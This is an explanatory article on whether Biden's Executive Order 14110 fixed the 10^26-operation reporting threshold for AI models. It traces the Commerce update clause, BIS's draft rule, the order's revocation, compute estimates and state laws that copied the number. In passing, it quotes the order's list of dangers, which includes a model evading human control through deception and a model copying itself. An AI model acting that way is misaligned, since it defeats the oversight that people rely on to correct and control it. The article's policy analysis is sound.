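# Did Biden's Executive Order 14110 permanently fix the 10^26 FLOP reporting threshold?

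## What did the order say about 10^26 operations?

President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 gave US government departments instructions on artificial intelligence (AI). It required developers to report to the government on any AI model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. An operation is one basic arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication. The order did not fix that number permanently. It told the Department of Commerce to set its own criteria for which models companies must report and to keep those criteria up to date, and 10^26 was the default until Commerce did so. The order did not ban models above the threshold, and the duty to report them lost its basis when President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

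In *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, the Institute for Law & AI calls the figure the "first living example" of a compute threshold, a legal line drawn at a given amount of computing.

### The legal basis

An executive order is a written directive, not an act of Congress, that a President uses to set policy and instruct federal agencies. Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders*, a Congressional Research Service introduction, that such an order has legal force only where the President draws on a power from the Constitution or a statute, and that a later President can generally revoke it. No number in an executive order can therefore be strictly permanent, but 10^26 could still have been fixed for as long as the order stood.

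Biden based the reporting requirement on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the President broad powers over domestic industry for national defence. *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes two of the main powers: the President can make companies put government contracts first, and can use loans and purchases to expand the production of critical goods. The AI requirement instead relied on section 705, which lets the President demand information and reports from any person when needed to administer the act, including for studies of what American industry can supply to national defence.

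The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of Commerce that handled the requirement, argued in the Federal Register (2024) that the government needs to know which companies are building the most capable AI models, how reliable those models are and how well their developers protect them against attack. BIS reasoned that makers of military equipment, signals-intelligence devices and cybersecurity software already use AI models.

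Henshall (2023), in *Why Biden’s AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far*, quoted Charles Blanchard, a former general counsel of the US Air Force and the Army, who thought this use of the act was "very aggressive" and could be challenged in court. Blanchard also thought a challenge unlikely, because almost all the companies concerned were already working voluntarily with the government on AI safety. Bloomberg Law, in *Biden’s AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023), named OpenAI, Microsoft and Google among these companies. Most of the act's powers lapse unless Congress renews them, and Phillips (2026), in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*, gave December 2026 as the next expiry date.

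### Which models the order was about

The duty to report fell on companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". Section 3(k) of the order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defines this as a model that is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and is applicable across a wide range of contexts. It generally learns by self-supervision, which means predicting parts of the data rather than learning from labels that people have added. It must also perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gives three examples: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically,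 and evading human control through deception.

A model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards against dangerous uses. In *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), an annotated copy of the order from the think tank Center for a New American Security, director of studies Paul Scharre explains that this is because users can easily train such safeguards away, sometimes for a few hundred dollars.

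The definition depends on what a model can do and contains no number of operations. Henshall reported that week that, in Scharre's view, experts did not yet know how to define the models dangerous enough to qualify. A developer cannot reliably know what a model can do before training it, but can estimate how much computing the training will take. Computing is therefore a convenient but rough stand-in for capability. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) calls it an imperfect proxy for risk, useful for identifying models that warrant notification and a closer look but not for deciding on its own what precautions a developer should take. The paper also recommends that regulators update such thresholds as the technology changes.

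### What the number counts

The 10^26 figure refers to training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model. These are usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are arithmetic steps on numbers stored in a form much like scientific notation. The order also counts integer operations, which involve only whole numbers. It does not explain how to count compound steps, but BIS later proposed following the industry convention, which counts multiplying two numbers and adding a third as two operations.

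A total is different from a rate. Operations per second measure how fast hardware runs, as kilometres per hour measure the speed of a car, while training compute is more like the length of the journey. Some press reports later confused the two. The order used both kinds of quantity, a total for models and a rate for computing clusters (large groups of linked machines), and simple division connects them. A cluster running at 10^20 operations per second, the order's figure for clusters, reaches 10^26 operations in

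10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds,

or a million seconds. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the run takes about 11.6 days.

No real cluster runs at its theoretical maximum for days, because chips spend much of their time idle, waiting for data. Tim Fist, a fellow at CNAS, estimated that a cluster with a maximum of 10^20 operations per second would need around 50,000 of the best AI chips of 2023. He assumed that training would use 30% of their capacity, so 10^26 operations would take about 40 days instead of 11.6.

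The other way to get a feel for the number is through money. In March 2024 Jack Clark, in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, priced a training run of this size on the H100, then the latest AI chip from Nvidia. Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, assumed that the developer uses a low-precision number format in which the chip can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations per second, that training achieves 40% of that speed, and that an hour on one chip costs $2 with a bulk discount. The steps are as follows:

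- One chip performs 2 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 8 × 10^14 useful operations per second, or 2.88 × 10^18 per hour.
- Dividing 10^26 by 2.88 × 10^18 gives about 34.7 million chip-hours.
- At $2 an hour, that comes to about $69 million.

Clark's 34.7 million chip-hours would take 29 days on Fist's 50,000 chips. The difference from Fist's 40 days comes entirely from the assumed efficiency, which is 40% for Clark and 30% for Fist.

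Clark then multiplied the cost by 1.5 to allow for bugs and failed runs, which gave $104 million. The same calculation for Nvidia's older A100 chip, using that chip's price and efficiency, gave $119 million before any such allowance. Scharre (2024), in *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, used trends in training costs to estimate $155 million for the final run alone. These estimates use early 2024 prices and differ by a factor of two because they rest on different assumptions, but all imply that a developer needed something like $100 million to cross the threshold, which few companies could spend on one model. The cost also falls as chips improve, and Scharre projected that 10^26 operations would cost about $30 million in 2029.

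### Section 4.2, step by step

Section 4.2(a) gave Commerce 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to start requiring reports from two groups. Developers of dual-use foundation models had to report their current and planned training, who owned and held the finished model's weights (its trained parameters), and the physical and digital security protecting both the training and the weights. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Until the government's standards institute issued guidance on such tests, companies had to include the results of any testing they had done on a short list of dangers, including help with biological weapons, the discovery of software flaws and a model's ability to copy itself. The second group, anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster, had to report its existence, location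 and total computing power.

A company did not need government approval to train or release a model, as Scharre pointed out in the CNAS annotations. Biden also did not specify what would happen if the test results were alarming.

Section 4.2(b) determined which models and clusters the reporting duty covered. The first of its two sentences required the Secretary of Commerce to "define, and thereafter update as needed on a regular basis" the technical conditions for reporting, in consultation with the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence.

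The numbers come only in the second sentence, which opens with the words "Until such technical conditions are defined". For that period, Commerce had to enforce the reporting duty on the basis of three figures:

| What the default covered | Figure | Kind of quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Any model | More than 10^26 operations | Total for training |
| A model trained primarily on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations | Total for training |
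| A cluster in a single data centre, with network links of over 100 gigabits per second | 10^20 operations per second | Theoretical maximum speed |

The threshold for biological models is a thousand times lower than the general one. Fist interpreted the lower threshold as an attempt to cover narrow models, such as those for drug discovery, which can do harm at a much smaller size than a general-purpose system.

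On any ordinary reading, 10^26 was an interim threshold. The second sentence was probably included because reports had to begin within 90 days, and Commerce could hardly agree on lasting criteria with four other agencies in that time. Two days after the signing, Henshall explained that Commerce was to define the models and that the number would apply "in the meantime". In the CNAS annotations, Scharre noted the common criticism that progress in AI soon makes such thresholds obsolete, and said the update clause was meant to address it.

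Section 4.2(c) uses the same construction for foreign customers of US cloud companies, which rent out computing power. Biden directed Commerce to propose regulations requiring those companies to report any foreign customer who trained a large model with potential uses in malicious cyber activity. This directive relied on a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Section 4.2(c)(iii) required the Secretary to determine the technical conditions for such a model and revise them "as necessary and appropriate". Until the Secretary set those conditions, the default was again 10^26 operations.

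The only difference was that a foreign customer's model had to exceed 10^26 operations and also be trained on a cluster with a capacity of 10^20 operations per second, whereas under section 4.2(b) either a model or a cluster was enough to trigger a report. Fist saw a loophole in requiring both, since a foreign developer could avoid being reported by training an equally large model more slowly on a smaller cluster.

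### What the order left open

The 90-day deadline applied to the reporting duty. Biden set no deadline for the definition that was supposed to replace the interim figures, so Commerce could leave them in place for months or years without missing a deadline. Updates had no timetable either. "As needed" leaves the timing to the Secretary's judgement, while "on a regular basis" suggests a recurring review, and the order does not reconcile the two. By contrast, section 4.3 required agencies to assess AI risks to critical infrastructure within 90 days "and at least annually thereafter". The 10^26 threshold could change only if an official changed it, because the order had no rule for adjusting it automatically, for example to track the largest model of the year.

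The order also gives no reason for choosing 10^26. The usual explanation comes from a White House briefing that Scharre attended before the order's release. According to Henshall, Scharre recalled an official explaining that current models would fall below the threshold and the next generation of leading models would probably exceed it. This is one attendee's account of what an unnamed official said, but it fits the estimates of the time. Scharre put the training compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, at about 2.1 × 10^25 operations, roughly a fifth of the threshold. The compute used to train the largest models was doubling about every seven months, and on that trend Scharre expected the first model to cross the threshold in early 2024. He thought the number marked the point beyond which nobody had information, rather than a known hazard at 10^26 operations.

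The order set the threshold just above the best models of October 2023, so it was bound to become outdated. The order has no rule for whether to raise or lower it, and Biden left that choice to the Secretary of Commerce. Scharre set out the options in March 2024. If models of this size proved dangerous, Commerce might have to lower the threshold, because better algorithms let developers reach the same performance with less computing. He estimated that a model trained with 10^24 operations in 2028 would match one trained with 10^26 in 2024. If Commerce wanted to watch only the most advanced models, it would have to raise the threshold to keep pace with them. It could also deliberately keep the threshold at 10^26 to cover later models that got far more out of the same amount of computing.

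## Did Commerce ever change the number before the order was revoked?

Commerce never changed the number, which was still 10^26 when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, almost 15 months after Biden signed it. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) surveyed AI developers once and drafted a rule on regular reporting. The draft altered some of the criteria for computing clusters but kept 10^26 for general models, and BIS had not finalised it when the order ended.

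### The survey of January 2024

On 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline for starting to collect reports, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. BIS did not need a new regulation, because the Defense Production Act lets the government obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", and BIS already surveyed other defence-related industries under the same power. BIS's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), a September press release, calls it a pilot survey.

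The companies' answers are confidential because the act forbids officials to publish such business information unless the President finds that withholding it is contrary to the national defence. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many companies reported a finished or planned model above 10^26 operations.

### The proposed rule of September 2024

On 11 September 2024, BIS published a proposed rule in the Federal Register that would have added a section on AI to federal regulations (15 CFR 702.7). A proposed rule is a draft open to comment, and it binds nobody until the agency issues a final version. BIS accepted comments until 11 October.

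The survey had gone to companies that BIS chose, whereas the rule would have required developers to report without being asked. The rule would have applied to US citizens, permanent residents and organisations, including their foreign branches, and to anyone located in the United States. They would have had to email BIS every quarter if they were carrying out a training run above the threshold or acquiring a large cluster, or planned to do so within six months. BIS would then have sent questions on the subjects listed in the order, such as security and red-team results, with answers due within 30 days.

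A company with nothing new to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop, so a single large training run would have meant about two years of contact with BIS. BIS estimated the work at 5,000 hours a year for all companies combined, or about 330 hours each for 15 companies, the most it thought were over the thresholds.

The draft differed from the order's interim figures as follows:

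| Item | Interim figure in the order | BIS's draft |
|---|---|---|
| General models | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Models trained primarily on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations | No separate figure in the rule; BIS planned another survey at 10^23 |
| Speed of a cluster | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20 operations per second, "without sparsity" |
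| Network links in a cluster | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
| Location of a cluster | A single data centre | No such condition |

BIS gave no reasons for the changes to the cluster criteria. Tripling the minimum network speed would have exempted clusters with slower links, while dropping the single-site condition could have brought in clusters spread over several buildings or sites. Some AI chips can skip multiplications by zero, and their makers often advertise a higher speed that assumes this shortcut. "Without sparsity" meant that companies would have had to use the lower speed, so a cluster would have needed more chips to reach 10^20.

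The draft kept the same number for general models but applied it to any "training run", whereas the order had applied it to any model. BIS defined training broadly enough to include fine-tuning, the further training that developers give a model after the main run. It did not specify whether developers should add together the compute from the main run and later fine-tuning, which could determine whether they have to report a model whose main run fell just below the threshold.

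### What BIS said about the threshold

BIS listed the 10^26 threshold among its "proposed updated collection parameters" and asked for comments on it, so the final rule could have contained a different number. BIS also wrote that it expected to update the technical conditions as the technology advanced, citing the update clause in section 4.2(b).

BIS expected more companies to develop advanced AI over the next few years, but added that updates to the conditions might limit how many of them had to report. Only a higher or otherwise narrower threshold would have that effect, which hints that BIS had such a change in mind.

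The draft also describes how much the thresholds covered in September 2024, in a passage arguing that the rule would not burden small businesses. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. That range covers both models and clusters, so the number of companies with a model above 10^26 is not given separately. BIS also wrote that the model threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use".

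BIS's source for the second statement was *Tracking Large-Scale AI Models* (2024) by Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps public data on AI training. The same report projected that the largest models would pass 10^26 operations before the end of 2024 if training compute kept growing fourfold a year, and said that thresholds for monitoring models might need to rise. BIS kept its threshold despite this forecast. That choice is defensible if the purpose was to hear about the next generation of models, as the White House official quoted by Scharre had suggested.

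### What a final rule would have changed

A final rule with the same figure would have kept the threshold at 10^26 but changed its legal status. Commerce would have defined the technical conditions, as section 4.2(b) required, and the threshold it defined would have replaced the interim one for general models. BIS could still have amended it later, normally by publishing another proposal and taking comments. The threshold for biological models would have been less clear, since the rule set no separate figure for them. BIS apparently regarded the order's 10^23 as still in force for its planned survey.

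A final rule would also have been harder to remove than an executive order, because an agency generally needs another rulemaking to repeal a regulation. If BIS had finished the rule in time, the 10^26 threshold would probably have outlasted the order, at least until the new administration repealed it.

BIS had 101 days between the end of the comment period and the revocation, but the rule does not seem to have been a top priority. The Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* for the 2025 fiscal year, written while Biden was still in office, describes the four most important rules that BIS planned to issue, which concern connected vehicles, machines for making peptides, and two sets of export controls.

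### The proposal on foreign cloud customers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had published another proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, on 29 January 2024. It proposed that US cloud companies verify who their foreign customers were and submit the reports on those customers' AI training that section 4.2(c) of the order had called for.

The proposal carried out an executive order of January 2021 as well as Biden's, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Proposes "Know Your Customer" Requirements* (2024), a law firm's summary. Trump signed the 2021 order on the last full day of his first term, and it did not depend on Biden's. Revoking Biden's order in 2025 therefore removed the instruction behind the reports on AI training but left the one behind the identity checks.

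The cloud proposal did not become law under Biden either. In March 2025, AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, still listed it as proposed. The government's *Regulatory Reform Report*, a list of actions that agencies completed under Trump's deregulation programme in the 2025 fiscal year, includes neither this proposal nor the one on reporting by AI developers. Its only BIS item is about firearms licences.

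That list cannot show whether BIS formally withdrew the proposals, because an agency can also abandon a draft without completing any action on it. There is no known final version of either rule and no known withdrawal notice, so both proposals are best described as unfinished.

### The revocation

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 within hours of taking office. He did so through Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, which cancels dozens of Biden's orders and memoranda on many subjects.

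Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. It directed officials to review what agencies had done under Executive Order 14110, which it described as already revoked, and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with the new policy.

Some later papers confuse Executive Order 14148, which revoked 14110, with Executive Order 14179, issued three days later. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), for example, credits the revocation to 14179. The mistake is easy to make because 14179 is about AI and opens with a statement that it revokes certain AI policies, while the title of 14148 does not mention AI. Order 14148 ended Commerce's instructions, and 14179 dealt with the work that agencies had already done.

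Ansari also argues that Biden's order showed that reporting by cloud companies was feasible in practice. The record does not support this, because the cloud rule never got past the proposal stage. The January 2024 survey is better evidence, but it shows only that BIS could get answers from a small group of AI developers.

The revocation ended the interim thresholds, the clause for updating them, and Commerce's duty to require reports. No official was responsible for revising 10^26 any longer, and the number had no force in federal reporting. BIS kept its general power to survey industry, so it could still have chosen to survey AI developers. The proposed rule had cited the Defense Production Act and a 2012 executive order that delegates powers under the act, as well as Executive Order 14110, and only the last of these had been revoked.

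### Models above the threshold

No publicly released model was known to have passed 10^26 operations while the order was in force. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) lists Grok-3 as the first in its data to do so. xAI released Grok-3 in February 2025, the month after the revocation, and Epoch estimates that its training took 4.6 × 10^26 operations.

Among models released earlier, Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra has the highest estimate in a list by Epoch AI, at 5 × 10^25 operations, half the threshold. These figures are uncertain because many developers do not publish their training compute. Epoch often has to infer it from a model's scores on standard tests, and when it tried this method on models whose compute it knew, the results were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It gives no figure for a few models, including OpenAI's o1. A model could have crossed the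 threshold unnoticed before January 2025, but there is no good evidence that one did.

The release date also comes later than the training. A cluster with a maximum speed of 10^20 operations per second, running at the 30% efficiency that Fist assumed, performs 3 × 10^19 useful operations per second. For a model of Grok-3's size it would need

4.6 × 10^26 ÷ (3 × 10^19) ≈ 1.5 × 10^7 seconds,

or about 177 days. Even a cluster three times as fast would need 59 days. xAI was therefore very probably training Grok-3 while the order was still in force, and may have passed 10^26 before 20 January. Since developers had to report training in progress, the duty could have applied to Grok-3 months before the public saw it. Whether xAI reported it is not public.

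By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and it estimated that only two of them, Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, exceeded 10^26. Epoch calls its Opus 4 estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 speculative and thinks the true value is probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26, so the model may have been below the threshold. In a later summary, as of September 2026, Epoch lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26. The published estimates therefore put two models above the threshold with some confidence, and possibly a third.

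The real total by December 2026 is almost certainly higher than this minimum. In May 2025 Epoch AI projected around 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with about 10 in its more cautious scenario and about 80 in its most expansive. People can easily mistake these forecasts for counts.

Training compute grew more slowly in 2025 than the earlier trend suggested, at least for pretraining, the first and traditionally largest stage. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Epoch AI found OpenAI used less pretraining compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, which Epoch puts at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Chips were scarce, and developers had found that extra training after pretraining could improve a model more cheaply. Epoch's researchers expected OpenAI to return to larger pretraining runs with GPT-6.

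Epoch AI's central projection is that more than 200 notable models will have been trained with over 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2030. Epoch concluded that regulators who rely on such a threshold will have to either handle many models or raise the threshold over time.

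## How was the figure reported, and why did it come to seem fixed?

From the week Biden signed the order, journalists and lawyers correctly described 10^26 as an interim threshold. The number came to seem fixed mainly because many shorter accounts left out the update clause, and because Commerce never changed it. No known prominent account calls the threshold permanent. Some critics called it "hard coded" and "static", which is true in the sense that it could not change automatically, but the best known of them did not mention that Commerce had instructions to revise it.

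### Accurate accounts

Henshall, writing in TIME that week, correctly described the figure as a stopgap but did not mention that Commerce would then have to keep its own definition up to date. Readers may therefore have expected the threshold to change once and then stay fixed.

The law firm Mayer Brown summarized the draft rule in *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024). Two footnotes describe the order's thresholds for models and clusters as "subject to modification by Commerce", but the summary does not explain that they were defaults for Commerce to replace.

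In September 2024, the Associated Press (AP), whose stories many other outlets republish, reported that the order treated the 10^26 FLOP threshold as temporary and open to later adjustment. The statement appears in the full text of the story by technology writer Matt O'Brien, which ABC News published as *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*

Some lawyers still describe the threshold as provisional. In *Beyond FLOPs*, a 2026 commentary for Harvard's law and technology journal, Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn wrote that the thresholds were "intended to be temporary" and subject to further consultation and revision.

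Harned noted in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a 2024 briefing from the law firm Fenwick, that both the order and the European Union's AI Act leave room for updating their figures. Harned also wrote, incorrectly, that the 10^26 threshold applied only to models trained in a data centre capable of 10^20 operations per second. That condition applied only to foreign customers of US cloud companies.

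### The "per second" error

The Associated Press story of 4 September 2024 described the threshold's legal status correctly but at first got its unit wrong. It said developers had to report a model trained on 10^26 operations "per second", which it also wrote out as 100 septillion calculations each second. ABC News and the trade publication SecurityWeek published the same wording. The order's figure was the total number of operations used in training.

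The mistake makes the threshold absurdly high. A speed of 10^26 operations per second is a million times the 10^20 at which a company had to report a cluster. Fist estimated that a cluster of that reportable size needed about 50,000 of the best AI chips of 2023, so the faster machine would need

50,000 × 10^6 = 5 × 10^10 chips,

or 50 billion. At full speed it would finish a training run of 10^26 operations in one second. Anyone who took the sentence literally would have to conclude that the rule could not apply to any company on Earth.

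The terms are easy to confuse in this way. *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a guide for policymakers by the AI company Cohere, notes that engineers introduced floating-point operations in the 1950s and 1960s to measure computer speed. "FLOPS" still often means operations per second, while "FLOPs" is a plural. For totals, *Training Compute Thresholds* recommends "FLOP", without an "s". Harned made the opposite mistake from the AP, giving a cluster's speed as 10^20 FLOPs without "per second".

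Copies of the AP story on the websites of Tulane University and the television station KTVZ use the correct unit, referring to 10^26 operations in total. Tulane's copy explains these as calculations to train AI systems on huge amounts of data. The AP therefore seems to have fixed its text after the first copies went out. There is no known correction notice, and the copy at ABC News has the wrong unit.

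A shortened version, KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous*, contains both the wrong unit and the accurate sentence about the number being temporary. A photo caption in it also states that the order "placed operational limits on AI", but the order only required companies to report. The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz, whom the AP quoted, made a similar assumption when he objected to limits on "how much math you're allowed to do".

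### How the update clause dropped out

In the full AP story, the figure appears in the second paragraph, and the remark that it was temporary appears in the 21st of 25. Tulane posted only the first four paragraphs, with a link to the rest. Readers who stopped there learned that developers had to report models above 10^26, but not that Commerce could change the figure.

Many other accounts are incomplete in the same way. Cohere wrote that the order "sets" the threshold at 10^26 and did not mention the clause. The policy writer Dean Ball also left it out of *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, his spring 2024 essay for the newsletter Hyperdimensional. Even *Training Compute Thresholds* omits the clause from its summary and from its section describing the order, though it quotes the clause in a later section on updates and discusses it at length.

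The omission is easy to make because the order puts the number in a separate item, section 4.2(b)(i), which reads as a complete rule without the line above it that begins with "Until". Writers also often compare the order's 10^26 with the 10^25 in the EU's AI Act, and these comparisons tend to leave out how either number can change.

These writers said nothing false about the clause, and some clearly knew the number could change. Ball discussed whether the government would raise the threshold or leave it alone. Cohere recommended a different kind of threshold partly to spare policymakers frequent revisions. The misconception spreads mainly by omission, because a reader who sees only the number has no reason to think it is provisional.

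### What "hard coded" meant

The most detailed criticism came in July 2024 from Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who led Cohere's nonprofit research division. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) called the thresholds in both the order and the AI Act "hard coded" and "static". A hard-coded value is one that programmers write directly into a program instead of having the program calculate it. The description fits 10^26 in the sense that such a value stays the same until someone edits it, which may be easy to do.

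In section 5 of the essay, Hooker argues that fixed cut-offs suit quantities whose distribution hardly changes, such as the birth weights doctors use to decide which babies need extra care. The compute used for AI models varies widely and changes quickly, as does the performance developers get from it, so a fixed threshold is likely to end up too high or too low.

Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with one that selects the top 5 to 10% of models each year, ranked by an index in which compute is only one of several measures. If developers released 200 models in a year, a 5% rule would select ten, regardless of their size. Governments already use similar rules. The EU, for example, counts people as at risk of poverty if their income is below 60% of the median, so the cutoff changes with the median.

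Hooker does not mention the update clause anywhere in her essay. She predicts that policymakers will constantly have to revisit their thresholds, which she considers a burden and a threat to their credibility, and she notes that existing policy is often hard to change. But she also compares a single hard-coded number to absolutism, the view that some truths hold at all times and in all places. The comparison is unfair to the order, given its update clause.

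Hooker's wording was repeated more widely than her argument. The AP used "hard-coded" to introduce quotations from her, and Cohere's guide, which contrasts static with dynamic thresholds, is based on her essay. These descriptions are therefore not independent of each other.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who wrote *Training Compute Thresholds*, objected that Hooker's essay lacked "an accurate representation" of the existing regulations. They distinguish between a fixed value that regulators are instructed to revise and a value that changes automatically by a rule. The order set the first kind of value, whereas Hooker proposed the second.

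Heim and Koessler mention a rule that would set the threshold at a tenth of the compute used for the largest model so far. If GPT-4 was the largest in October 2023, the threshold would have started at about 2.1 × 10^24 operations. Grok-3 would have raised it to 4.6 × 10^25 in February 2025, about 22 times higher, without any decision by an official. They would still let regulators override such a rule, because it would not adjust to new evidence about which models are dangerous.

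Hooker's version would also have been awkward because the order required reports on planned training. A developer planning a training run in January cannot know whether the model will rank in the top 5% of those released by December. Regulators could use the previous year's ranking instead, but the threshold would then always lag behind the latest models.

### The case for calling it fixed

The order's instruction to revise the threshold had no deadline and led to no new threshold for models. Heim and Koessler thought officials should check at least every couple of months whether the threshold needed changing, which would have meant about seven reviews while the order was in force.

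Commerce had an early reason to reconsider the lower threshold for biological models, but no new figure took effect there either. Hooker reported that by July 2024 a model called xTrimoPGLM was already at six times the 10^23 threshold, and she saw no clear sign that models of this kind were riskier than earlier ones.

Early numbers can also influence later decisions, whatever their legal status. Hooker cites the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian on the "signaling power" of the order's threshold values, and she thinks those numbers probably shaped the discussion in the EU.

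Companies could treat 10^26 as fixed when deciding in 2024 whether they had to report a model, but they could not safely assume that the threshold would be the same for a model planned for 2026.

### Which way an update could have gone

Commerce would have had to decide what the threshold was for before it could choose a new number. Suppose it wanted to keep tracking the same level of capability. Scharre's estimate that 10^24 operations in 2028 would match 10^26 in 2024 means that the compute needed for a given performance falls a hundredfold in four years, or 1,461 days. The order was in force for 448 days, so by the end the threshold would have had to fall to

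10^26 ÷ 100^(448/1461) ≈ 2.4 × 10^25 operations.

Suppose instead that Commerce wanted to hear only about models beyond the current best. The compute used for the largest models was growing about fourfold a year, so the threshold would have had to rise to

10^26 × 4^(448/365) ≈ 5.5 × 10^26 operations.

Assuming steady trends, the results differ by a factor of more than 20 after less than 15 months. The main considerations, most of which come from Heim and Koessler, are as follows:

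| Development | Reason to lower the threshold | Reason to raise it |
|---|---|---|
| More efficient algorithms | Developers need less compute to reach a given capability | More small companies and academics can train capable models, so more of them face the paperwork |
| Cheaper computing | None, since a model of a given size is no more dangerous | More companies can afford to cross the threshold |
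| Better knowledge of risk | Models below the threshold turn out to be dangerous | Models above it turn out to be harmless |
| Changes in threats and defences | More people want to misuse AI, or it helps attackers more than defenders | Society becomes better at preventing or absorbing harm |

Heim and Koessler expect a precautionary threshold to rise as knowledge improves, because regulators begin by covering models that might be dangerous and can stop covering them once they know more. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, but Heim and Koessler treat the pace of algorithmic progress as the fastest rate at which the threshold might need to fall, because defences can improve too.

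A government that raises the threshold to spare companies paperwork accepts more risk from the models it exempts, because cheaper chips do not make a model trained with 10^26 operations any safer.

Ball thought that neither raising the threshold nor leaving it alone would work. If the government kept raising it to match the largest models, smaller companies would soon reach the same capabilities with less compute and escape notice. If it stayed at 10^26, much of the industry would eventually come under government oversight. Ball therefore wanted to stop using compute thresholds to trigger regulation of models. He accepted that reporting requirements for the very largest training runs could stay, and reporting was the only duty the order attached to 10^26.

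### Whether compute was the right measure

Many objections to 10^26 are about whether training compute is a good proxy for risk, not whether Commerce could change the number. Scharre called computing power a "crude proxy" for capability when Henshall interviewed him, but he also recognised that the order provided for updates.

Training compute is an imperfect proxy for capability. Hooker and *Training Compute Thresholds* both cite research finding that improvements made after the main training run can help a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20. A model trained with 10^25 operations might therefore perform like one trained with 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. The top of that range is twice the order's threshold, yet the developer would not have had to report the model. Lowering the threshold twentyfold would cover it, but would also cover many weaker models that had no such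 improvements.

Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn add the example of distillation, in which developers train a model on another model's outputs and get strong capabilities with a fraction of the compute. They also worry that some developers would stop training just short of a threshold and release a less reliable model. Changing the threshold would only change where those developers stop.

In the AP story, Yacine Jernite of the AI company Hugging Face argued that the measure was already becoming obsolete as smaller models improved. Anthony Aguirre, director of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety laws, agreed that thresholds do not capture exactly what regulators want, but thought that was a poor reason to do nothing.

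The update clause could have let Commerce change the measure as well as the number. Biden told Commerce to define "technical conditions", a phrase that didn't limit the conditions to an amount of compute. Commerce could probably have added tests of capability, or even adopted a self-adjusting threshold like the one Hooker proposed, as long as the models still met the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model.

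## Why does 10^26 appear in later laws, and can it be changed there?

The 10^26 threshold remains in law after Executive Order 14110 because other lawmakers copied it into their own laws. Trump's revocation of the order in January 2025 ended the federal reporting duty but had no effect on state statutes. California, New York and Illinois now define a "frontier model" as a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 operations. In all three states, officials may recommend a different number, but only the legislature can enact one. The number is therefore harder to change under these statutes than it was under the order, in which Biden told the Commerce Department to keep it up to date.

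| Text | What a model above 10^26 triggers | Added test | Who can change the number | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Safety protocol, shutdown capability, yearly audit | Training cost over $100 million | A state agency, from 2027 | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| AI Diffusion rule | Licence to export the model's weights | Weights not published | BIS | Commerce announced its withdrawal in May 2025 |
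| California SB 53 | Public report on each new model, incident reports | Revenue over $500 million for the heavier duties | Legislature | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California, with faster incident reports | Same | Legislature | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in New York, plus a yearly audit | Same | Legislature | Signed in July 2026, with duties starting in stages from 2027 |
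| Federal FRONTIER Act | Safety framework, yearly audit | Revenue and AI spending | A Commerce official, who may only raise it | Bill in committee |

### How the number spread

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047, was the first state bill to use the 10^26 figure. The figure almost certainly came from the order, because the bill also uses the order's interim figures for the speed and network links of a computing cluster.

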